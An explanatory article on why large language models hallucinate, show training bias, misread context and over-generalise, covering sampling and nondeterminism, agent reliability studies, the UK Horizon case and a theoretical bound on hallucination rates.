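# Hallucination, Training Bias, Misread Context and Over-generalisation in Large Language Models

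## How language models produce text, what ordinary software promises, and the four failures

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on text to assign probabilities to the next token, which lets it generate text. LLMs read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs, as do many tools that write code, search documents or summarise medical papers. Almost a billion people used general-purpose AI systems by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The report also lists fabricated information, flawed code and misleading advice among the systems' continuing failures.

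Four kinds of failure have attracted most of the research. LLMs produce fluent falsehoods (hallucination), treat or describe social groups differently because of their training (embedded training bias), misread a request or its context (contextual misinterpretation), and apply a finding or pattern to cases it does not cover (over-generalisation). Calculators and databases rarely fail in these ways, and much of the difference comes from how LLMs produce text.

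### One token at a time

Suppose the text so far is "The trial lasted". The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. With made-up numbers, "twelve" might get 0.40, "six" 0.30, "eight" 0.15, and all other tokens together 0.15. The program then picks one, usually by a weighted random draw known as sampling. Say it draws "twelve". The text is now "The trial lasted twelve", and the whole computation runs again: "weeks" 0.75, "months" 0.20, everything else 0.05. After "weeks", a full stop gets 0.60. The probability of this particular ending is the product of the steps, 0.40 × 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.18. For any continuation w₁ … wₙ of a prompt c, the rule is

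P(w₁, …, wₙ | c) = P(w₁ | c) × P(w₂ | c, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | c, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁).

The prompt did not identify the trial, but the model still produced a duration because "twelve weeks" is a common way for such sentences to continue. If the prompt had included a paper about an eight-week trial, the probability of "eight" might have risen to 0.97, and the sentence would very likely have been right. The procedure is the same in both cases and has no step that compares the sentence with the trial. Cossio (2025) points out in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* that factual accuracy is not the direct goal of token prediction. The output is accurate only to the extent that probable text is also true. Why training leaves a gap between probable text and true text is a separate mathematical question.

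Newer products add to this loop. Reasoning models generate intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before the answer, and many systems fetch documents or run a calculator. These additions can help a great deal because they change the text on which the next token depends, but the model still generates the answer token by token.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers that set the strength of connections in a neural network. In pretraining, developers run the model over a huge body of text and adjust the weights so that it predicts each next token better. No programmer writes the weights directly. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Brunello, 2026) puts the training text of small open models at 2 to 15 trillion tokens. Wikipedia has about 6 billion, or 0.3 per cent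 of the lower figure, so most of the rest has to come from the open web, where the text is of much lower quality and nobody can check it piece by piece.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but is poor at answering questions or following instructions, as Anthropic's *Glossary* notes. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it further on example answers, then use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may come from people ranking answers, or from an automatic check on tasks that allow one, such as mathematics and code.

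After training, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model, so information specific to a conversation has to reach the model through the context window. This is the text the model can take into account at once, including the prompt, files and earlier turns. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists 1 million tokens for models such as Claude Opus 5.5, and equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. When a long chat nears the limit, the software replaces earlier messages with a summary, and the model loses access to any detail the summary omits.

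### What ordinary software promises

A person who types 7 × 8 into a calculator expects 56 every time. In *Promptware Engineering*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared conventional programs with software built on prompts. In a conventional program, the same input gives the same output, a specification defines the right output, and invalid input produces an error message. When a result is wrong, an engineer can step through the code to find the faulty line. Real programs sometimes fall short of this, though database queries and compilers come close. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) sensibly claims repeatability only for identical inputs in identical environments.

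An LLM that samples its tokens is designed to vary its output, even for the same input. The temperature setting controls how far sampling strays from the most probable token. Anthropic warns that even a temperature of zero does not make output fully repeatable, and some models no longer allow developers to change the setting. *Claude Fable 5*, a page from Amazon's cloud service AWS, gives 1.0 as the only permitted value for that model. OpenAI advises developers to tie a product to one dated version of a model and to build tests around it. Of the promises ordinary software makes, though, repeatability is probably the least important for truth, because a model that always gives the same output for the same input and settings could still answer "twelve weeks" about an eight-week trial every time.

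The lack of a specification is a deeper problem. A compiler can be checked against a language standard, but no comparable document exists for "summarise this trial for my patient", and many different summaries would be acceptable. *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (2025) observes that a prompt both describes the wanted result and modifies the program's behaviour. Rewording a request to make it clearer therefore also changes what is being tested. Test suites for generated code and proof checkers for generated proofs partly make up for the missing specification, but most everyday requests have no such outside check.

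An error message requires a check that can fail. A database stops with an error if a query names a table that does not exist, and it returns zero rows if no patient matches. Next-token prediction contains no such check. Any input, however senseless, produces probabilities and therefore text. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests, illustrates this with a request for information about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist; the reply praises its unique collection of novels. Post-training can make abstention (declining to answer, for example with "I don't know") a likely reply to such a request. But an abstention is also generated text, with a probability like any other, so it may not appear when it is needed.

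Developers also can't trace the error to a line of code, because nobody wrote the rule that failed. Whatever produced the error is spread over billions of weights. Researchers can measure some of what happens inside a model, but developers mostly debug by rewording the prompt and trying again, which Chen and colleagues describe as heuristic and experimental.

### One task, four wrong outputs

An invented example illustrates the four failures. A doctor gives an LLM a short paper on a trial of drug A, a blood-pressure medicine. Forty-eight adults aged 40 to 65 took either the drug or a placebo for eight weeks, with 24 people in each group. Systolic pressure fell by 9 mmHg more in the drug group, and six people in that group reported dizziness. The doctor types, "Summarise this trial for Amina Yusuf, 71, a retired engineer."

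| Failure | Sentence in the summary | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | "The benefit was still present a year later." | The paper describes no follow-up after week eight. |
| Embedded training bias | "Ask a family member to explain the tablets to you." | When the doctor changes the name to Emily Clark, the summary gives the trial's figures instead. |
| Contextual misinterpretation | "Your blood pressure fell by 9 mmHg during the trial." | Yusuf is the reader of the summary and took no part in the trial. |
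| Over-generalisation | "Drug A lowers blood pressure and is a good choice for older adults." | Nobody over 65 took part, and the paper recommends nothing. |

A hallucination is a fluent statement, presented as fact, that is false or unsupported by the given source. Studies do not apply the "presented as fact" condition consistently. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences and found that only 35 per cent defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought hallucination should be kept apart from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work. A wrong answer such as "possibly a year, but I am not sure" therefore counts as a hallucination in some studies but not in others, which makes their error rates hard to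 compare.

Embedded training bias is a systematic difference in how a model treats or describes groups, acquired from its training data or training process. The sentence about the family member contains no false statement, and a reader who saw only Yusuf's summary might find it kind. The difference shows only when the two versions are compared. A single pair could differ through sampling alone, so establishing a systematic difference takes many pairs.

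A contextual misinterpretation is an error caused by the model misreading the request, the conversation or the supplied material. In the example, the model misread the word "for" and wrote a summary about Yusuf, when the doctor wanted one for her to read.

Over-generalisation means applying a pattern, rule or finding to cases it does not cover. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, defined it precisely enough to count instances in summaries of research. They looked for three changes: a statement about a definite number or set of people becomes one about a whole category, the past tense becomes the present, or a description becomes advice. The sentence in the table makes all three changes. They compared each summary with the original text and did not assess whether the broader claim was justified. Drug A may well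 lower blood pressure in older adults, but a user who asked for a summary of this trial has received a claim that the trial did not make.

### Errors against the source and errors against the world

That last point also applies beyond over-generalisation. Suppose the paper misprints the dose as 50 mg when the tablets contain 5 mg. A summary that repeats "50 mg" is faithful to the paper but false. If the model instead writes "5 mg" because it was trained on other texts about the drug, the summary gives the correct dose but is unfaithful to the paper. Whether that is an error depends on what the doctor wanted.

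According to Brunello, researchers in machine translation first used the word "hallucination" for fluent output that was detached from the sentence being translated. Researchers later distinguished two types: an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one adds something that cannot be confirmed from it. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that the added material can be true. Once people began asking chatbots questions without supplying a document, there was often no source to compare the answers with, and a second pair of terms came into use. Factuality means agreement with the world, and faithfulness means agreement with the input.

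Bang and colleagues think that this muddled two problems, and they separate hallucination from factuality. They define a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the input or the training data, whether or not it is true. In one of their examples, a model whose training data end in September 2023 names Tokyo as the most recent host of the Summer Olympics. By late 2024 that answer is wrong, but it matches the training data, so it is not a hallucination. In another, a model receives a document that places the 2024 games on Mars and answers "Paris" when asked where, according to the document, they took place. That answer is true, but it is a hallucination because it contradicts the document. The distinction is useful in practice because abstention reduces hallucination without adding knowledge, while supplying documents can correct outdated facts. The drawback is that outsiders seldom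 have access to the training data, so Bang and colleagues build questions from Wikipedia, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it.

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes the same distinction. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) raises a slightly different objection, that "faithfulness versus factuality" mixes up where an error came from with the standard used to judge it. The labels also depend on the definition used. The invented one-year benefit in the drug summary is extrinsic under the older definition, because the paper neither supports nor contradicts it, but it could be intrinsic under Bang and colleagues' account, which includes content that the input does not support.

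Classifications also differ on whether misread context counts as hallucination. Bang and colleagues count it as hallucination, attributing intrinsic hallucinations to a failure to understand the input correctly. Cossio lists contextual and instruction inconsistencies as types of hallucination. One of several schemes Brunello reviews treats misunderstanding a retrieved document as a cause of hallucination rather than a type. One of Brunello's examples is a good reason to give misread context a separate name. A user asks for a Spanish translation of the question "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies that the capital of France is Paris. The reply is useless to the user but true, so a definition of hallucination based on false or unsupported statements would not cover it.

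### The case for "confabulation"

Some authors would replace the word "hallucination" with "confabulation", the clinical term for false memories produced without intent to deceive. In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus, and Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that LLMs have no sensory experiences. They concede that fewer people understand "confabulation". de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, also prefer "confabulation" for chatbots, but find "hallucination" a better fit for speech-recognition software that transcribes words nobody spoke. They exclude errors copied from training data, where the model is "simply misinformed". *Confabulation* (2024) says that "confabulation" may also be less stigmatising for people with mental illness, but acknowledges that both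 words borrow from human psychiatry and so encourage readers to imagine that the model has a mind.

A more serious difficulty is that "confabulation" already has conflicting technical meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses it for claims that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Its example is a question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, which a model sometimes answers correctly and sometimes incorrectly under identical instructions. Kim and colleagues reserve the word for errors that persist through every rephrasing and setting they try, with no correct answer and no expression of doubt. If the model answers correctly on another attempt, they call the error a "semantic illusion". The sotorasib error is therefore a confabulation under the first definition and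 a semantic illusion under the second. "Hallucination" is a poor metaphor, but replacing it with "confabulation" would not end the confusion.

### Where the failures overlap

One sentence can fit several of the four terms because they describe different things about an output. Hallucination concerns how the output relates to the facts or the source. Bias concerns how it compares with what someone from another group would have received. Misread context and over-generalisation describe how the answer went wrong. "Your blood pressure fell by 9 mmHg" results from a misreading and is also a false statement presented as fact. The claim about older adults over-generalises and is also unsupported by the paper.

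Stereotypes are the clearest case of overlap. *StereoDetect* (2025) defines a stereotype as an over-generalisation about a social group that most of a society endorses. A model that applies one to Yusuf is therefore both over-generalising and showing bias. A model can also show bias without any stereotype, for instance if it gives one group shorter answers.

Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026), in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, give an example of bias, over-generalisation and fabrication occurring in the same output. They showed people abstract art and Rorschach inkblots and collected the words that came to mind, then asked others to predict the words that members of a given group would offer. Two LLMs did both tasks, with instructions such as "You are a Republican" for the first. The researchers then had a model guess from the words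 alone which of two groups they came from, where 50 per cent is chance. For Republicans and Democrats, the guesses were right 49 per cent of the time using people's own associations and 65 per cent using people's predictions. For words from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, the figures were 51 per cent for associations and 90 per cent for predictions. GPT-4o mini had predicted a sharp political divide in reactions to inkblots that was nearly absent from the real responses. When a different model did the guessing, it was right 84 per cent of the time using GPT-4o mini's predictions and 57 per cent using people's, so the contrast does not depend on a model recognising its own style. Both LLMs were small and already old by 2026, and larger models may do better.

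Researchers study each failure mainly through one design. Most figures on hallucination come from factual questions with known answers, often put to a model without documents or web access. Researchers test for bias mainly with paired prompts that differ only in the name or group mentioned. To study misread requests, they spread information over several turns of a conversation or place it in long or misleading material. To detect over-generalisation, they compare summaries with their originals, as Peters and Chin-Yee did with 4,900 summaries, or alter a familiar problem and check whether the model still gives the familiar answer. The overlaps between the failures limit all of these designs. A factual test can show that an answer is wrong, but not whether the model misread the question. Similarly, paired prompts can expose a difference in treatment without showing which answer was better.

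## What happens when the same prompt is run many times

An LLM answers the same prompt differently on different runs partly because it uses random sampling. Some variation remains even when developers turn random sampling off, because of the way computers add numbers. Running one prompt many times lets researchers measure both kinds of variation and find errors that appear on every run, which randomness cannot explain.

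### Temperature and the random draw

A model first computes a raw score, or logit, for every token, and the softmax formula converts the logits into probabilities. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, write it with a temperature T. For a token i with logit yᵢ,

pᵢ = exp(yᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ / T),

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Dividing by a small T stretches the gaps between logits, and the exponential turns those gaps into large ratios.

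Suppose only three tokens could follow "The trial lasted", with made-up logits of 2.0 for "twelve", 1.7 for "six" and 1.0 for a third token. At T = 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 5.47 and 2.72. They add up to 15.58, so "twelve" has a probability of 7.39 / 15.58 = 0.474. At T = 0.1 the scaled logits are 20, 17 and 10, which makes "twelve" e^(20 − 17), or about 20, times as likely as "six".

| Token | Logit | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.1 |
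|---|---|---|---|---|
| "twelve" | 2.0 | 0.405 | 0.474 | 0.953 |
| "six" | 1.7 | 0.349 | 0.351 | 0.047 |
| "eight" | 1.0 | 0.246 | 0.174 | 0.00004 |

At a temperature of exactly zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips it and picks the token with the highest logit, a method called greedy decoding. Because nothing is drawn at random, the same prompt should produce the same text every time.

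### Why temperature zero still varies

The same prompt often doesn't produce the same output each time. One reason is that computers store most fractions to a fixed number of binary digits and round after each addition, so a total can depend on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in LLM software. Near 1, BF16 can represent only numbers about 0.0078 apart. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so adding 1 produces 1.0078. If 0.0016 is added to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and it does so again when 0.0027 is added. The exact sum is 1.0043. In FP32, a more precise 32-bit format, both orders give the same result for these three numbers.

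Small differences in the computed probabilities don't change which token ranks first when it leads by a wide margin, but they can when two tokens are nearly tied. In one pair of runs that Yuan and colleagues compared, the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent, while the second gave "have" 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent. Greedy decoding therefore chose a different word in each run, and the two answers diverged from there.

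Researchers disagree about why the order of addition changes between runs. A common explanation, which Yuan and colleagues repeat, is that parallel threads on a graphics processor (GPU) finish in an unpredictable order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 blog post by the AI company Thinking Machines, rejects this. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one GPU gave exactly the same result each time, and a typical LLM needs no operation whose result depends on which thread finishes first to generate text.

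The post instead attributes the differences to server load. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, which is larger when the service is busier. To keep all the processor's cores occupied, GPU software splits up long sums differently for small and large batches. The numbers for the same request may therefore be added in a different order at busy and quiet times. As a result, each user's answer depends slightly on how many other people are using the service, even though no text passes between them.

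This seems the better explanation. Atil and colleagues found that outputs varied when models ran on commercial servers, but when they ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, the output was deterministic. Yuan and colleagues deliberately changed the batch size and hardware, so their measurements fit either explanation.

Thinking Machines ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba. The runs produced 80 distinct answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, through Feynman's date of birth. They first differed at the next token, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

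The company then rewrote the GPU routines to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The rewritten routines are slower. With a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds on the standard software, 55 seconds on the first repeatable version and 42 seconds after an improvement to one routine. Thinking Machines attributes much of the slowdown to unoptimised code, so the gap may shrink.

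### How much the answers change

The first difference between the Feynman answers is harmless, because Queens is in New York City. Tests with an answer key can detect differences that matter more. Atil and colleagues gave five models eight sets of multiple-choice questions, ten times each, at temperature zero and with a fixed random seed. On some sets, the best run scored 5 to 15 percentage points above the worst. The wording varied far more than the answers. On a set of logic puzzles, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs for 99.6 per cent of the questions, but produced identical text for only 36.8 per cent. Longer outputs were less stable, as would be expected if each extra token gives the model another chance to choose differently between almost equally likely options.

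Yuan and colleagues could control the conditions more tightly because they used open models on their own machines. They ran four small models under twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, always with greedy decoding. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the score of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. The two models without a long chain of thought varied by less than 2 points even in BF16. The AIME is a small test, so a few changed answers move the score a lot. On a larger set of mathematics problems, the same reasoning model varied by only about 1 point. To get most of the benefit of FP32 with less memory, Yuan and colleagues wrote software that stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32.

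*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical noise barely changed token probabilities close to 0 or 1 but significantly affected those between 0.2 and 0.8. The noise was about the same size in different models. If a model's answers change a lot from run to run, it is therefore probably because the model already gives several continuations similar probabilities, or because it writes long answers.

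Newer models can perform quite consistently on a well-defined task. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 wrote test cases for software requirements in three separate runs, and its success rate stayed close to 96 per cent. Users cannot set GPT-5's temperature, so the runs used whatever sampling settings OpenAI had chosen. Even so, the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements.

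A harder test of repeatability is to ask a model for a list and compare the items across runs. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) gave eight open models a set of prompts and asked them to list the rules, conditions and other instructions in each one. Labels in the text already marked most of these items, so the models only had to copy them. Sarkar repeated identical calls and measured the overlap between two runs by dividing the number of items they shared by the number of distinct items across both. Two lists of five items with four in common would score 4 / 6 = 0.67.

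The average overlap ranged from 0.96 for the most consistent model to 0.39 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. In 72 per cent of the model–prompt pairs, the runs did not fully agree on the list. When Sarkar tested real prompts without labels on a partly different set of models, the average fell to 0.22, and in 15 per cent of the pairs the repeated lists had no item in common. Some of the disagreement could have come from one item appearing under two names, but standardising the names raised the average only to 0.25. Ordinary sampling, as well as numerical noise, may have contributed to these differences.

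Sarkar also audited the paper's own results, and most of them held up poorly. When Sarkar redrew the sample of prompts 10,000 times, gpt-oss-120b stayed last in 99 per cent of the draws, but the model in first place kept its position in only 68 per cent. By the time of the audit, ten weeks after the measurements, the provider had withdrawn four of the eight models, so nobody can repeat the study as Sarkar ran it.

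### Small changes to the prompt

Users rarely repeat a prompt character for character. Changing only the line breaks gives an LLM different tokens and may change the probabilities it computes, whereas a database returns the same rows whether a query takes up one line or five. Sclar and colleagues drew attention to this sensitivity in 2024, and Sarkar cites their work as evidence that formatting alone can change the conclusions of an evaluation.

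Many services put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user doesn't see, before the user's prompt, and it may include the current date. *Dating the Model* (2026) reports that these hidden dates affect test results. When the date was held fixed, the model in its experiments gave identical outputs across repeated runs. Some apparent randomness is therefore a response to a different input, and the paper suggests "practical non-determinism" as a more accurate name for it.

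*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton, is the most recent broad test of rewording. It tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked as agents, which use tools such as web browsers and databases to carry out a task in several steps. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of the instructions for each task. "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" should lead to the same action, but many models did worse after rewording. The latest models had improved only modestly. Changes to the format of the tools and their data, such as reordered fields or a different date style, did little harm to most models' performance.

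The measure Rabanser and colleagues used probably understates how much rewording changes an agent's results. They divided an agent's accuracy on paraphrased instructions by its accuracy on the originals and capped the result at 1. An agent that solved only tasks 1 to 50 with the original wording and only tasks 51 to 100 with the new wording would get a perfect score.

### Agents that succeed only some of the time

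Agents act on their output, so a different token in one run may mean a different refund or a deleted file. An agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of attempts has only a 59 per cent chance of succeeding five times in a row (0.9⁵), assuming the attempts are independent. Evaluators cannot tell from a single run's accuracy score whether the agent always fails the same tenth of tasks or has a one-in-ten chance of failing any task.

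Rabanser and colleagues therefore measured consistency separately. They ran every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it, and recorded the share of successes, p. A task's consistency score is (2p − 1)². Five successes out of five give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. No successes also give 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. This is deliberate, since the score measures whether a user can expect the next run to go like the last one, and accuracy has to be measured separately.

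By this measure, all 15 models did poorly. The tests were 165 general research tasks from GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, after the researchers excluded 24 τ-bench tasks in which an earlier audit had found errors. Over two years of releases, accuracy rose much faster than the overall reliability score, which combines consistency, tolerance of changed conditions and the quality of the agent's confidence estimates. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of solving a task and so can vary more between runs.

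Rabanser and colleagues also found that agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes a distinction from high-performance computing between external determinism, where the final result is the same, and internal determinism, where every step is the same. Internal determinism may not matter to a user who only wants a parcel tracked, but it will matter to an auditor who has to establish why a bank's agent moved money.

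These results cover two sets of tasks, with one supporting program for each, but they make it hard to argue that inconsistency is disappearing by itself as models become more capable.

### The same wrong answer every time

If engineers removed all the variation by using greedy decoding (temperature zero), the model would always give its most probable answer, whether or not it was true. In the three-token example, that answer is "twelve", which has the highest logit on every run. If the trial really lasted eight weeks, the model gives the true duration 17 per cent of the time at temperature 1 and never at temperature zero. If the trial lasted twelve weeks, the same change raises the model's success rate from 47 to 100 per cent.

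Real models show the same split between consistency and correctness. One of the question sets Atil and colleagues used has 100 college mathematics questions. The breakdown below follows from their published rates for the ten runs, in which each prompt included five worked examples.

| Result over ten runs (number of questions) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Right every time | 34 | 44 |
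| Right in some runs and wrong in others | 5 | 44 |
| Same wrong answer every time | 55 | 6 |
| Wrong every time, with different answers | 6 | 6 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was more consistent than GPT-4o, giving the same answer in all ten runs to 89 questions, compared with GPT-4o's 50. It was also less accurate, with a median score of 38 per cent compared with 69. Removing the variation could have corrected at most five of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers, whereas GPT-4o answered 44 questions correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others. Randomness can therefore account for a large share of one model's errors and almost none of another's on the same test. Both models are old, and the proportions for current ones will differ.

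The table also shows why some variation is worth keeping. When an answer changes between runs, that is a sign it may be wrong, and methods that detect hallucinations by resampling rely on these changes. They would not flag the 55 questions on which GPT-3.5 Turbo repeated its mistake.

Sarkar checked the models' lists against the labels in the prompts and found a milder mismatch between consistency and accuracy. Mistral Large 3 was slightly more consistent than the smaller Ministral 3 8B, with an overlap of 0.80 against 0.77, but it recovered 84 per cent of the labelled items, compared with 94 per cent for the smaller model. Across all the models, about one in five items marked as copied matched no label in the prompt.

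Repeatability helps engineers reproduce and study errors, and it helps researchers tell a real improvement from a lucky run. But many products don't need the model itself to be repeatable. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that variation matters only if it reaches the states of a process that count as authoritative. For example, an LLM might word a refund request differently each time without doing harm if a fixed rule decides whether to pay.

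### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Conventional software can also repeat a false answer. Horizon, the UK Post Office's accounting system, reported shortfalls in the accounts of local branches. From 1999 the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of branch operators for theft and fraud (Bentham's Gaze, *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*). In December 2019 the High Court judge Mr Justice Fraser concluded that software errors could have caused such shortfalls. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) puts the reported number of convictions between 1999 and 2015 at more than 900. An Act of Parliament quashed the convictions in 2024.

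Programmers wrote Horizon's rules, and some were wrong. It was not trained to produce plausible text, as an LLM is, and it had no temperature setting, so printing a branch's accounts a second time would probably have produced the same false shortfall. Unlike an LLM's errors, these faults were in code that an engineer could correct, but this did not help a defendant who had no access to the code.

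A change in English law made the defendant's position harder. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a prosecutor who relied on a computer document had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document's accuracy. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section without replacing it, and Parliament did so in 1999. According to the UK Government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), the common law has presumed since 2000 that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. If the defence shows that the software may have malfunctioned, the burden passes back to whoever relies on the evidence. IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020) points out that the Law Commission's wording referred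 to "mechanical instruments", which the Commission took to include computers.

The government opened a review of the presumption in January 2025 and took evidence until 15 April. It proposed to include evidence generated by software, explicitly including AI, and to exclude material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. It promised to publish a summary of the responses "in due course".

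Almost a year later, members of the House of Lords were still asking for the outcome. On 10 March 2026 they debated an amendment that would have abolished the presumption and required courts to satisfy themselves that computer evidence was reliable whenever a party reasonably challenged it. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that Baroness Chakrabarti, who proposed the amendment, withdrew it. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the postmasters, had left a meeting with the minister believing that she preferred to change the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. That would leave the presumption in place. Another minister, Lord Stockwood, has spoken of work to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", according to GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*.

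Capture, the Post Office system that preceded Horizon, was also faulty. According to Parallel Parliament's record of the same debate, Lord Beamish said the first appeal over Capture was on its way to the Court of Appeal and the Post Office was opposing it. Baroness Kidron raised the question of AI, asking how a person could contest such evidence without access to the system behind it. She warned that keeping the presumption when hallucinations are common would create distrust in the law.

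Her concern raises a problem that did not arise with Horizon. An accounting system that reports a false shortfall is malfunctioning, because its specification requires the accounts to be right, but an LLM that outputs a made-up fact may be running exactly as designed, on faultless hardware and with the same output every time. Evidence that the computer was "operating properly" would then be true, but it would be almost no help in deciding whether to believe the output.

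## Mathematical arguments for why models state falsehoods

A language model can state falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text is true. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, proved a lower limit on how often this happens after pretraining. They also argued that the problem persists afterwards because of how researchers grade models. Other work uses the theory of computation to prove that every model must be wrong about something. Neither set of results rules out a system that declines to answer when it lacks the facts, although such results have led many people to call hallucination inevitable.

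### Checking a text and writing one

Kalai and colleagues relate writing to the simpler task of checking whether a text is valid. They divide a set of plausible texts into valid texts, V, and errors, E. The training text comes from a probability distribution that contains no errors. In the checking task, which they call Is-It-Valid, a checker labels each item valid or invalid. Half of the items come from the training distribution, and half are errors picked uniformly at random.

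Any language model can act as the checker, because it assigns every text a probability. It labels a text valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues proved that

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when checking − |V|/|E| − δ.

The error rate when writing is the total probability that the model gives to texts in E. The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more wrong texts than right ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the model's output above the 1/|E| threshold and the share of the training distribution above it.

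A checker can make two kinds of mistake. It can accept an error or reject a valid text. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the checker accepts it only if the model would write it with a probability above 1/|E|. Accepted errors are therefore at least twice as common in the model's writing as in the test. For the second kind of mistake, suppose 30 per cent of the training distribution lies below this threshold, so that rejected valid texts make up 15 per cent of the test. If the model is calibrated, about 30 per cent of its own writing also lies below the threshold. Valid texts can account for very little of this, at most |V|/|E|, because each has a probability of 1/|E| or less. The rest, close to 30 per cent, must be errors.

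Suppose a user asks for the birthday of a person whom the model's training text happened not to mention. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the true date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is 2/364, or about 0.005. Assume that the distribution behind the training text always gives the date.

| What the model outputs | 2 × checking error | δ | Lower bound on writing errors | Actual rate of writing errors |
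|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 365 dates equally often | 1.000 | 0 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| Always "I don't know" | 1.000 | 1 | none | 0 |
| Always the same wrong date | 1.003 | 1 | none | 1 |
| Always the true date | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |

The model that spreads its probability evenly has learned nothing about the person, and the bound is almost exactly its true error rate. The model that always abstains has a large δ, because it only writes a sentence that the training distribution never produces for this question, so the bound does not rule out a low error rate. The same is true of the model that repeats one wrong date, so a large δ makes accuracy possible without guaranteeing it. At temperature zero, the first model would also repeat a single date, almost certainly a wrong one.

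The proof applies to any method of fitting a probability distribution to text, not only to generating one token at a time, so a different architecture would not avoid the problem. Real training text also contains errors, which would normally raise the rate of false statements.

### Why pretraining leads to calibration

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days when they forecast a 30 per cent chance of rain. The δ in the theorem is a weaker measure of calibration because it compares two totals at a single threshold.

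Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes δ small. Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log(probability) over the training text, so the loss falls as the model assigns that text higher probability. Suppose 70 per cent of the training distribution lies above the threshold but only 60 per cent of the model's output does. Multiplying each of the model's probabilities above the threshold by a number slightly greater than 1, then rescaling all its probabilities to add up to 1, would reduce the loss. The slope of the loss under this adjustment has magnitude δ, so if δ is not zero, training can still reduce the loss, provided the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment.

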